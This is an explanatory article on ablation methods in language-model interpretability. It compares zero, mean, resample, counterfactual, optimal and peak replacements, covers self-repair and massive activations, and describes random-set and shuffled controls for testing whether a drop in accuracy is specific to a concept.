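In a redundant network, the spare copy exists before the experimenter removes anything. A running network can also respond to the removal through self-repair, in which later layers change their output and restore the answer. McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 as the Hydra effect. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026), they found that removing an attention layer from a language model caused later layers to change their behaviour and compensate.

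Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, though the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to small groups of MLP neurons and some to the model's final normalisation step.

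Normalisation can offset part of the damage from removing a unit, even when no other unit duplicates its function. Suppose the final vector is (4, 3) and the model's output is the first value divided by the vector's root mean square. The root mean square is 3.54, so the output is 4 / 3.54 = 1.13. Removing a head that contributed 2 to the first value changes the vector to (2, 3). If the divisor stayed the same, the output would fall to 2 / 3.54 = 0.57. But the root mean square also falls, to 2.55, so the output is 2 / 2.55 = 0.78, which recovers 39% of the loss.

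An experimenter can separate redundancy from repair by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with all later components fixed at their original outputs. The fixed run gives the direct effect of the removed units on the answer. If the normal run does less damage than the fixed run, the later components have compensated. If the two runs do equally little damage, the removed units had little direct influence on the answer.

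Self-repair makes a small drop ambiguous, because the network may have relied on the removed units until they were removed. It also complicates gradient rankings such as attribution patching. A gradient is computed on the intact network, so it can miss a backup component that becomes active only after damage. Khemais cites work by Gong and colleagues on nine models, in which dormant backups distorted gradient-based importance scores.

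### When every patch flips the answer and no removal does

Khemais shows that patching and removal can disagree completely even when no component repairs anything. The theory treats a yes-or-no decision as a sum of contributions from several components, such as attention heads or MLP blocks:

s(x) = b + Σ β_i α_i(x).

Here α_i(x) is the activation of component i on input x, β_i is the weight with which it affects the decision, and the answer depends on whether the score s is above zero. Suppose input A has a positive score and input B a negative one. Patching component i in B with its value from A changes B's score by β_i(α_i(A) − α_i(B)), which depends on how much the component's activation differs between the two inputs. Zeroing the component changes B's score by −β_i α_i(B), which depends on its activation in B but not in A, so either change can be large when the other is small.

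Khemais constructs an example in which each component has a weight of 1 and an activation of 1 on A and −0.5 on B. With three components and b = 0.5, the scores are 3.5 for A and −1 for B. Edits to B then have these effects (the row for mean replacement follows from the same sum):

| Edit to input B | Score | Does the answer flip? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | – |
| Patch any one component from A | 0.5 | Yes |
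| Set any one component to zero | −0.5 | No |
| Set any one component to its mean, 0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| Set all three components to zero | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching any one of the three components with its value from A flips the answer, but removing any one does not, because the other two can sustain the decision. Each component therefore looks decisive when patched and dispensable when removed. Both results are correct. Testing a larger k resolves the apparent contradiction, because removing all three components does flip the answer.

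Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer. Each prompt listed pairs of keys and values, followed by a question about the value of one key. In format A, the question contained the key itself. In format B, it contained a substitute that the network first had to translate back to the key. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP block from one format to the other flipped the answer in 85% of cases. But after Khemais edited the weights to remove the corresponding directions, the network still answered 57% of the questions correctly in the format that patching had flipped. These experiments removed directions from whole blocks rather than removing individual neurons, and the networks were tiny, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how common the disagreement is in large models.

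The theory also describes how accuracy can fall to 50% while most of the ability survives. If a removal eliminates exactly what distinguishes the two formats and changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, both inputs end up with the average of their original scores. The network then treats both formats alike, so it gets one question in each pair right and the other wrong. Khemais calls this conditional collapse. The exact conditions never hold in a trained network, but across 39 removals in five networks, both inputs ended up on the predicted side in 44.5% of pairs.

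One of the five networks failed on a different question format depending on how much was removed. After Khemais removed part of a single attention head, the network wrongly translated the key in 93% of format A questions but still answered 96% of format B questions correctly. When Khemais also removed part of the same layer's MLP block, the network answered 99.7% of format A questions correctly but took the substitute at face value in 98% of format B questions. Averaged over equal numbers of the two formats, accuracy is close to 50% after either removal, even though the larger one almost completely restored accuracy on format A.

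## Direct comparisons of zero, mean and other replacements

Han and colleagues compared three replacements on the same neurons. Zero and the mean did nearly the same damage, while counterfactual values did four times as much as the mean. Other comparisons gave very different results. In one, zeroing destroyed a model's performance, but mean replacement did not harm it.

### What each replacement removes

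A unit's activation on an input x is its average, μ, plus a deviation that depends on the input:

a(x) = μ + δ(x).

Zeroing removes both the mean activation μ and the input-dependent deviation δ(x), while mean replacement removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance. The split suggests that mean replacement is better for locating a concept, because μ is constant and so carries no information about whether a particular subject is singular or plural. Later layers may also depend on μ for unrelated reasons, and zeroing removes it.

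The other common replacements differ in what they put in the unit's place:

| Replacement | Value of the unit on input x | What stays in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the unit |
| Mean | μ, the average over a reference set | Whatever is constant over that set |
| Peak | The unit's most common value | A typical value |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's output least | The least harmful constant |
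| Resample | Its value on a random input | A real value from the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a paired input with a different answer | Everything the two inputs share |

Usage varies between researchers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, uses "resample ablation" for the paired version.

The average squared size of the edit is σ² for mean-ablation, σ² + μ² for zero-ablation and, if the reference set resembles the test inputs, 2σ² for resampling. For unit A in the two-unit example, these values are 0.04, 100.04 and 0.08 respectively.

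The usual objection to zero, that later layers may never have received it in training, can also apply to the mean. Suppose a unit is +1 or −1 equally often, and a later neuron passes on only positive values. The later neuron normally outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5. If the unit is replaced with its mean, which is 0, the later neuron always outputs 0. Resampling avoids this by supplying a value that the unit really takes, but that value comes from another sentence and may contradict the rest of the layer. Li and Janson (2024) object more broadly, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, that the other units in a layer nearly determine each unit's value, so almost any replacement produces a combination that the model has never encountered.

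Li and Janson consider zero-ablation an accurate test for networks trained with dropout, because these networks have often received zeros from silenced units during training. They add that dropout tends to spread a network's computation over redundant units, which makes concepts harder to locate.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found the most extreme disagreement between zero-ablation and mean-ablation. In LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 language model, up to four activations in a layer's output are far larger than the rest. They occur in units 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation is about 0.2.

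The researchers set these activations to zero in layer 2, where they first appear, and let the model continue as normal. In a second run, they replaced the activations with their averages over 100 passages of text. They did the same in layer 4 of the larger LLaMA2-13B. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better), and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks, where guessing would score about 40%.

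| Edit | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm. Sun and colleagues concluded that the massive activations work as fixed biases, and that the model depends on their large size but hardly uses their variation. In later layers, attention heads attend mostly to the tokens that carry these values, so zeroing the values disrupts attention throughout the model.

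Both edits were needed to show this. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which applied the same pair of edits to more models, explains that zeroing tests whether the model depends on the values at all, while mean replacement tests whether they must vary with the input.

Massive activations could easily mislead a search for units that encode grammatical number. Suppose an experimenter records activations at the full stop of 500 plural and 500 singular sentences, then ranks the units by the raw difference in class means. The largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141, so its means would typically differ by about 9 by chance. An ordinary unit could differ by only far less, even if it tracked number perfectly, so unit 1415 or 2533 would probably rank first. Zeroing that unit would then reduce agreement and every other ability to chance. Standardising the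 units before ranking them, or replacing the activation with its mean instead of zero, would prevent this error.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applies the same reasoning to attention heads, citing the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The researchers mean-ablated the first-layer heads of a small model that predicts number sequences. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that these heads were comparatively unimportant. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the model's predictions hardly depend on variation in the heads' output. They may still depend on the heads' average output, which mean-ablation preserves.

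### Deletion, spoofing and the optimal constant

Like Pochinkov and colleagues, Li and Janson separate the loss of information, which they call deletion, from the harm done by the replacement value, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the input look like a different one or create a combination of values that later layers cannot handle.

They illustrate this with a model that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information disappears and the model responds sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite. The model relied on the component equally in both cases, so the extra loss comes entirely from spoofing.

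To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant a* that minimises

E[L(M(x; a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far the two predictions differ. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of theirs, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. If everything after the component is linear and L is squared error, the optimal constant is the mean. Mean-ablation is therefore the best choice in a linear system, and it can be a poor one when the later layers are strongly nonlinear.

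Li and Janson compared the replacements on each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They got the counterfactual values by running the same sentence with other names.

| Replacement | Average added loss | Optimal loss as a share of this (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
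|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, choosing a better constant would have avoided about 89% of the damage from zeroing and about 67% of the damage from using the mean. Zeroing also produced the ranking of components least similar to the counterfactual test's, so a researcher who zeroed components one at a time to find the important ones would have made a noticeably different list from one who used the counterfactual test.

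Counterfactual values come close to the optimal constant for the median component because the paired prompts share most of their words, so there is little for the replacement to conflict with. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) chooses them over zero to limit the harm from unfamiliar values. But the pairs have to line up token by token. "The keys on the table" and "the key on the table" line up, but adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position. Ordinary resampling has the same problem. Li and Janson found that resampling did much less harm on a task where every prompt followed one template than on indirect object identification, where the templates differ.

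The choice of replacement can also affect how well a whole circuit appears to perform. Li and Janson looked for sets of connections in GPT-2 small that can perform indirect object identification when all the others are ablated. With 1,000 of the 32,491 connections left intact, the best circuit under the optimal constant had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual values, 62% less than under the mean and 88% less than under resampling. They also tested a circuit that earlier researchers had built by hand. Under the other replacements, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and about 84% less loss than the hand-built one. Under the optimal constant, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

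One objection is that a fitted constant could give the model help that it would not otherwise have. A control makes this less likely. Random circuits with optimal constants had an average loss of 2.72, against 0.18 for the circuit found by search, so good constants do not make any circuit work. However, Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. Optimal ablation gives the best performance the model could achieve without the component's information, which may be better than its performance if the component failed.

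Position-specific means can leak information when prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the mean would come from that prompt alone, so replacing the activation with it would change nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Peak values

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation for units with lopsided or two-peaked activation distributions. They sort a unit's activations into narrow bins, find the bin with the most activations and set the unit to that bin's midpoint. They assume that a unit has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that setting the unit to this value should cause the least disruption.

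The experiment removed attention units from four models in steps of 10%, using three random orders. The table shows how often a model's top prediction was the correct token. For resampling, the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B, 50% removed | Mistral 7B, 90% removed | RoBERTa, 50% removed | RoBERTa, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
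| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Resample | 17.9–27.0% | 1.0–7.4% | 16.1–24.8% | 2.3–7.6% |

Before any removal, Mistral scored 60.1% and RoBERTa 73.0%. With half the units removed, the three constant replacements scored within about four points of each other in both models. In an image classifier, they were within one point. This fits the finding that most of these units are centred on zero, which makes the three edits nearly the same. Resampling did much worse, as the formula for squared edit size predicts, but most of its values came from nonsense text, which made the test harsher than drawing them from ordinary sentences.

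With 90% of RoBERTa's units removed, the ranking of the replacement constants reversed, and peak ablation did worst. The model got about nine in ten tokens wrong under every method at this level, so the ranking is poor evidence about which replacement is least disruptive.

### Results that depended on the replacement

The choice of replacement can decide whether a circuit appears to exist. In a hobby project on Gemma-2-2B, an experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that responded when a sequence began to repeat. Zeroing one attention head in that layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head drove the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the same prompts raised the activation by 7%. Replacing any other head's output with its mean did not lower the activation either, and the largest change was a 14% rise.

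Both results can be correct, because the head may add a constant that helps keep the feature active while the variation in its output contributes little. If so, the zero-ablation result does not show that the head detects repetition. The two methods agreed on a different head, whose removal reduced a second, related feature by about 30% under both.

The experimenter also removed growing numbers of features and measured how often the model copied the correct token. Before any were removed, it did so 58% of the time. Removing the top 5 features lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, the top 10 by 4.7, the top 25 by 8.9 and the top 50 by 10.1, while removing 50 random features lowered it by less than 1. The ability was therefore spread over many features, though the last 25 added little. With two other training seeds, removing the top 50 lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points. These results come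 from one layer of one model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Guo and colleagues provide broader evidence that a feature's average activation can account for much of the effect of zeroing it. If g is the rate at which the output changes with a feature's activation z, the estimated effect of zeroing the feature is

−E[g z] = −E[g] E[z] − Cov(g, z).

The first term comes from the feature's average activation. Subtracting the mean from z removes this term, so only the covariance remains under mean replacement. The covariance was the larger term in 52% of estimates for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma-2-2B, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the GPT-2 and Llama figures come from only 46 and 23 estimates. In every model except GPT-2, the larger part of the estimated effect therefore usually came from the average activation, which mean replacement would have kept.

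The choice of replacement also determined the outcome of a comparison between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether Pythia models use different connections to copy rare and common tokens. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to produce D. The researchers searched for circuits separately in four frequency bands and a mixed control, and picked out the connections that appeared in only one condition. Adding these to a core shared by all the circuits improved accuracy in every condition, but slightly more in the one they came from. The table gives this extra improvement in percentage points. The counterfactual replacement values came from a paired, corrupted prompt.

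| Model | Counterfactual | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in all five models when the replacements were counterfactual values. It was not significant in any model when they were means, and it almost disappeared when they were zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the advantage was an artefact of the counterfactual values.

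These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Under zero-ablation, accuracy in the three largest models fell below half a percent, too low for any circuit to show an advantage. Under mean-ablation, the advantage in those models was two to four times as large as with counterfactual values. It varied too much to reach significance, but that doesn't show it was absent. When the researchers added a fifth band of very rare tokens, the advantage under mean-ablation had a p-value of 0.041 in two models, though they treat that test as exploratory. Their main conclusion, that the circuits are largely interchangeable, has better support, because connections from one condition helped the others 81–97% as much under counterfactual ablation.

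*Thinking Sparks!* compared attention heads from the original model with heads that became important when the model learned to reason. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mean-ablation showed too little difference between the two groups. Mean-ablating five heads from either group lowered the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50. The researchers used zero-ablation for the rest of the study, arguing that mathematical reasoning varies too much in length and content to provide a suitable reference set for computing the mean.

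That concern is reasonable, since an average over unrelated reasoning steps may be a poor replacement at any one of them. But the pilot also fits the simpler explanation that the model relied about equally on variation in both groups' outputs. If zero-ablation separates the groups and mean-ablation does not, the difference may lie in the heads' constant outputs. Choosing the replacement that gives the larger contrast also biases the test towards the hypothesis. The researchers therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

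The ranking of units can also depend on the replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods that were good at finding important components under counterfactual ablation did much worse under zero-ablation. This makes sense for attribution patching, because a unit whose activation is large but identical on both paired prompts gets a score of zero, even though setting it to zero may greatly harm the model's performance.

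### The replacement defines the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Their main example is indirect object identification, where the corrupted prompts use the same sentence templates with three unrelated names. Replacing activations with their average over these prompts removes the information about who gave what to whom but preserves the sentence structure and the expectation that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. If researchers instead zero everything outside the circuit, the circuit has to supply the grammar as well.

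Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to replace a part's output everywhere or only along one connection
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it

A comparison of seven well-known studies found that no two matched on all six choices of method, and that circuit scores were highly sensitive to changes that seemed insignificant. A score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, so the scores of two circuits are comparable only if they come from the same test.

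For units that might hold grammatical number, the replacements correspond to different questions:

- **Zero:** can the model still choose the right verb if these units contribute nothing at all?
- **Mean over general text:** can it do so if they contribute only what they contribute on average?
- **Mean over simple sentences, half singular and half plural:** can it do so if it can tell from these units that there is a subject, but not which number it has?
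- **Counterfactual:** does changing what these units signal turn "are" into "is"?
- **Optimal:** how well could the model do without their information?

The third question is the closest to whether these units represent the concept. Replacing their activations with a mean over general text also removes information about topic, tense and position, so agreement might suffer for reasons unrelated to grammatical number.

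The choice of replacement also changes what 50% accuracy means. Suppose a set of units carries all of the model's information about grammatical number, and the test set is balanced. Replacing the units with a constant makes the model give the same answer every time, so accuracy is 50%. Resampling gives the units the right number by chance in half of the cases, so accuracy is again 50%. Counterfactual values always give them the wrong number, so accuracy falls to 0%. Under counterfactual ablation, a fall to 50% therefore means that half of the answers flipped and the other half held because of information elsewhere in the model. *Matryoshka attribution* shows the same shift in a different score. On its agreement tasks, the score's floor was 0 with counterfactual values and about 0.5 with zero-ablation, so the researchers had to rescale it.

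### When zero and the mean agree

Many comparisons find little difference between zero-ablation and mean-ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their importance to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6% and replacing them with the mean lowered it by 36.3%, with standard deviations of six to seven points. General abilities fell by 1.0% either way. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small was the most important of 24 components for recalling facts, whether the researchers zeroed the components, replaced their values with the mean or swapped their values between prompts. The method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) found smaller circuits than competing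 methods in one weight matrix of GPT-2, with both mean and zero replacement. Li and Subramani also found close agreement between the two replacements in their control experiments.

Some of this agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two methods can rank the same component or algorithm first but give different estimates of the damage each removal does. The agreement still needs explaining alongside the disagreements, and three possible explanations are the type of unit, the share of the model removed, and the size of the units' means relative to their spread.

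| Comparison | Parts replaced | Amount replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Single activations | Up to 4 values in one layer | Zero destroys the model, the mean has no effect |
| *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* | Attention heads | 5 of 1,024 | Similar damage |
| Gemma-2-2B project | Attention head | 1 | −57% with zero, +7% with the mean |
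| Pochinkov and colleagues, Mistral | Attention units | 50% | 48.0% accuracy with zero, 49.7% with the mean |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, three largest models | Connections | Most of the model | Under 0.5% accuracy with zero, at least 14% with the mean |

Neither the type of unit nor the share removed explains when the methods agree. The table includes attention-head ablations where they agree and others where they disagree. The smallest edit produced the most disagreement, while removing half of Mistral's attention units produced very little.

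The ratio of mean to spread better predicts whether zero- and mean-ablation will give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* provides the most direct test, because the researchers repeated one experiment in seven models. They replaced the activations of the top 1% of units for each grammatical phenomenon in BLiMP, once with zero and once with the mean, and correlated the resulting accuracy drops. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average activations were around 0.0001 or less, and the correlations were between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often significantly different from zero.

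The same experiment also gives reason to doubt that mean-ablation is the more precise method. Mean-ablating the selected 1% of units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop did not depend on which units the researchers selected. This may be because they computed the means only from final tokens, and those values may be unusual at earlier positions.

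*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports a similar pattern for weights, the fixed parameters that a model multiplies its activations by. Replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix, which is very close to zero, had almost the same effect as zeroing them. The median difference in the effect on the model's predictions was 0.008 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2%. The difference rose to 0.070 (about 17%) with a separate average for each row of the matrix, and to 0.190 (about 55%) with a separate average for each column.

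For the massive activations, the mean is about 18 times the standard deviation in LLaMA2-7B and 88 to 98 times in LLaMA2-13B. This ratio only indicates whether zeroing and mean replacement are different edits, and the model may be insensitive to both. For example, an activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its mean is not negligible compared with its spread, yet zeroing a few such activations did no harm.

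The number of units removed also matters. Suppose that each removed unit contributes a constant of 0.05 to some later score, plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. For one unit, the constant is negligible. For 10,000 units whose constants all have the same sign, the constants add up to 500, while the combined variation has a standard deviation of 100. If the signs are random, the constants typically add up to about 5. Zeroing thousands of units can therefore shift the score a lot even if each unit's average looks close to zero.

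This may be why zero-ablation is least reliable when researchers keep a small circuit and remove everything else. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* reports that a circuit needed more components to perform well when the researchers zero-ablated the rest of the model than when they mean-ablated it. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), researchers used mean-ablation to select important attention heads in two Llama models, then repeated their tests with zero-ablation. Zeroing the selected heads still did clear damage, but results varied more when they kept only those heads and zeroed the others.

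An experimenter can check for this problem before ablating anything. One pass over the reference set gives each unit's mean and standard deviation, and the gradient of the model's output at the chosen layer gives a rough estimate of how much the combined means would shift that output. If the shift is small compared with the model's usual margin between "is" and "are", zero-ablation and mean-ablation should give similar results. If the shift is large, a drop under zero-ablation may have little to do with grammatical number.

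## Control experiments: is the drop specific to the concept?

A well-chosen replacement value limits the harm that the edit itself does, but removing almost any units from a network does some damage, as the random removals in the BLiMP experiments did. A drop in agreement accuracy is therefore evidence about grammatical number only if it exceeds the drop from a comparable removal that has nothing to do with number. What counts as comparable depends on which other explanation the experimenter wants to rule out:

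| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same number of random units | Removing any k units would do this |
| Random units from the same layers and of the same type | That part of the network is fragile |
| Equally active units, or a perturbation of equal size | The edit was unusually large |
| Units selected for another concept | Removing any important units would do this |
| The same units, tested on another task | The removal damaged the model in general |
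| New test data | The selection picked up chance differences |

### Random sets and p-values

Suppose that removing the ten top-ranked units lowers agreement accuracy by 15 points. The experimenter then removes 19 random sets of ten units. Three sets cost nothing, five cost 1 point, five cost 2, three cost 3, two cost 4, and one costs 16. If the selected set were no different from a random one, all 20 sets would be interchangeable, and the selected set would have a 2 in 20 chance of causing one of the two largest drops. The p-value is therefore 0.10. In general,

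p = (m + 1) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random sets and m is the number that do at least as much damage as the selected one.

The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. With 19 sets, it can't fall below 0.05, even if ablating the selected units does far more damage than ablating any random set. An experimenter who tests sixteen concepts and corrects for the number of tests needs a p-value of about 0.003 for the strongest result, which requires at least 319 random sets.

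Damage from random removals is often skewed, because most sets contain nothing important and a few do. Assuming a Gaussian distribution therefore gives a p-value that is far too small here. The 19 random drops have a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 3.5, so a drop of 15 is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.0002 if the drops were Gaussian.

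In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) ran this kind of control on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. For each of 16 elements of the Python language, he zeroed the 5% of MLP neurons that responded to it most (7,373 neurons) and compared the result with zeroing 200 random sets of the same size. He measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, at places where Python's grammar dictates what comes next. At the end of the model's main training, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (units of natural logarithm) more than the random average. Because the random damage had a long tail, Wilam counted how many of the 16 sets did more damage than the random average, rather than expressing the difference in standard deviations. Fourteen did, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of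 the time. This is good evidence about the 16 sets together, but weaker evidence about any one of them, because beating the average is much easier than beating 95% of random sets.

Using only a few random sets as controls is risky because one set that includes an indispensable layer can dominate the average. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised perplexity more, on average, than removing the same number of targeted layers, but that average covers only five random sets.

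### Matching more than the number of units

Random units from anywhere in the network are too weak a control if the selected units are all in a sensitive layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a stricter control that compares the selected attention heads with ten random draws from the same layers. In one model, OLMoE, removing the heads selected for indirect object identification changed accuracy by about 17 points, 34 times the average for the random draws. That ratio is inflated by the small random average, which was only 0.5 points. The random draws had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the selected heads were about three standard deviations from the random average. When the selected heads were mostly in layer 0, the random draws varied too much to be a good baseline.

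A large ratio between the effects of removing a concept's direction and removing a random one can also be due simply to the width of the network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's direction from the residual stream reduced the separation between classes by a median of 2,552 times as much as removing a random direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any given direction, so in a wide network removing it hardly affects the concept. Removing the concept's own direction would therefore be expected to have a larger effect. Selected units can pass this kind of comparison and still be dispensable, as they were in the BERT study of machine-written text.

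A ranking may also favour unusually active units, and removing these is a larger edit than removing typical units from the same layer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, controlled for this in language models that accept speech. The models received a person's description of a picture, as audio or text, and classified the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. The researchers selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons that most clearly fired more often for one group, zeroed them, and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Seven of the 24 selected sets passed this comparison. In the most striking case, zeroing the "healthy" neurons in Kimi-Audio flipped 88% of its correct "healthy" answers, while zeroing random sets flipped 16%. The researchers then compared the eight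 sets with the largest effects against new controls that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected neurons, and six of the eight still stood out.

Controls can match the size of an edit in other ways. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until ablating it removes a vector as long as the one removed by ablating the selected features. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* compares its critical neurons with others that have unusually large weights. Removing these other neurons did some harm but did not cause the collapse seen when the critical neurons were removed.

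The choice of control heads can decide the result. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one attention head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output weights of similar size.

### The same perturbation, shuffled

Any two sets of units differ in many ways, so matching them on one property leaves others uncontrolled. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoided the problem by building the control out of the ablation itself. Mean-ablation changes a block's output x by

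Δ = μ − x.

The control takes the changes that the real ablation makes and adds them to x in a shuffled order, using the same shuffle for all images. If the real change in four units is (3, 0, −1, 0), the shuffled one might be (0, −1, 0, 3). It is added at the same place and has the same length, √10, but the numbers are added to the wrong units. The original output stays in place, so the shuffled version disturbs the network without erasing what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled version, the block's content mattered.

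They tested MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence by a different mechanism. For comparison, they used two classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. The table gives the loss of accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images, in percentage points. The shuffled figures are averages over ten shuffles.

| Block removed | Real ablation | Shuffled | Difference |
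|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, average of 12 blocks | 0.34 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| MambaVision-T, most damaging block | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 1 | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 0 | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |

In MambaVision-T, the shuffled perturbations did nearly the same damage as the real ones. In an ordinary ablation study, the block in the second row would have ranked as the most important in the model, but mainly because it sits where the network is most sensitive to any disturbance. This argument depends on the DeiT-Small and Swin-T results, which show that the method can detect when a block's content matters.

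Part of the contrast is due to scale, since a block whose removal causes a drop of 0.3 points can't have a content effect of 4 points. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical content effect by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, the content effect is similar in MambaVision-T and Swin-T and much larger in DeiT-Small.

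The shuffle can move large changes into units whose activations are normally small, which may be why the control did seven times as much damage as the ablation in layer 0 of DeiT-Small (last row of the table). A second control keeps each unit's change in place and flips its sign at random. This is gentler, since about half the units still receive the real change, but it led to the same conclusion in MambaVision. Single shuffles were also unreliable. In the first block of Swin-T, the apparent content effect was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 with ten.

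A block can carry relevant content even if removing it alone shows only a small content effect. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together caused a drop of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Shuffled perturbations of all six caused a drop of 7.8 points, using the same shuffle for every block in a stage so that the perturbations reinforced one another as the real ones do. The other 12.8 points depend on content that the single removals did not reveal, as expected if the blocks can partly substitute for one another.

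The result of this comparison also depends on the reference set used to compute the means. At a higher image resolution, the researchers found an average content effect of 0.23 points when they recomputed the means. The effect disappeared when they reused means from the lower resolution, because the mismatch added irrelevant damage to both the ablation and its control.

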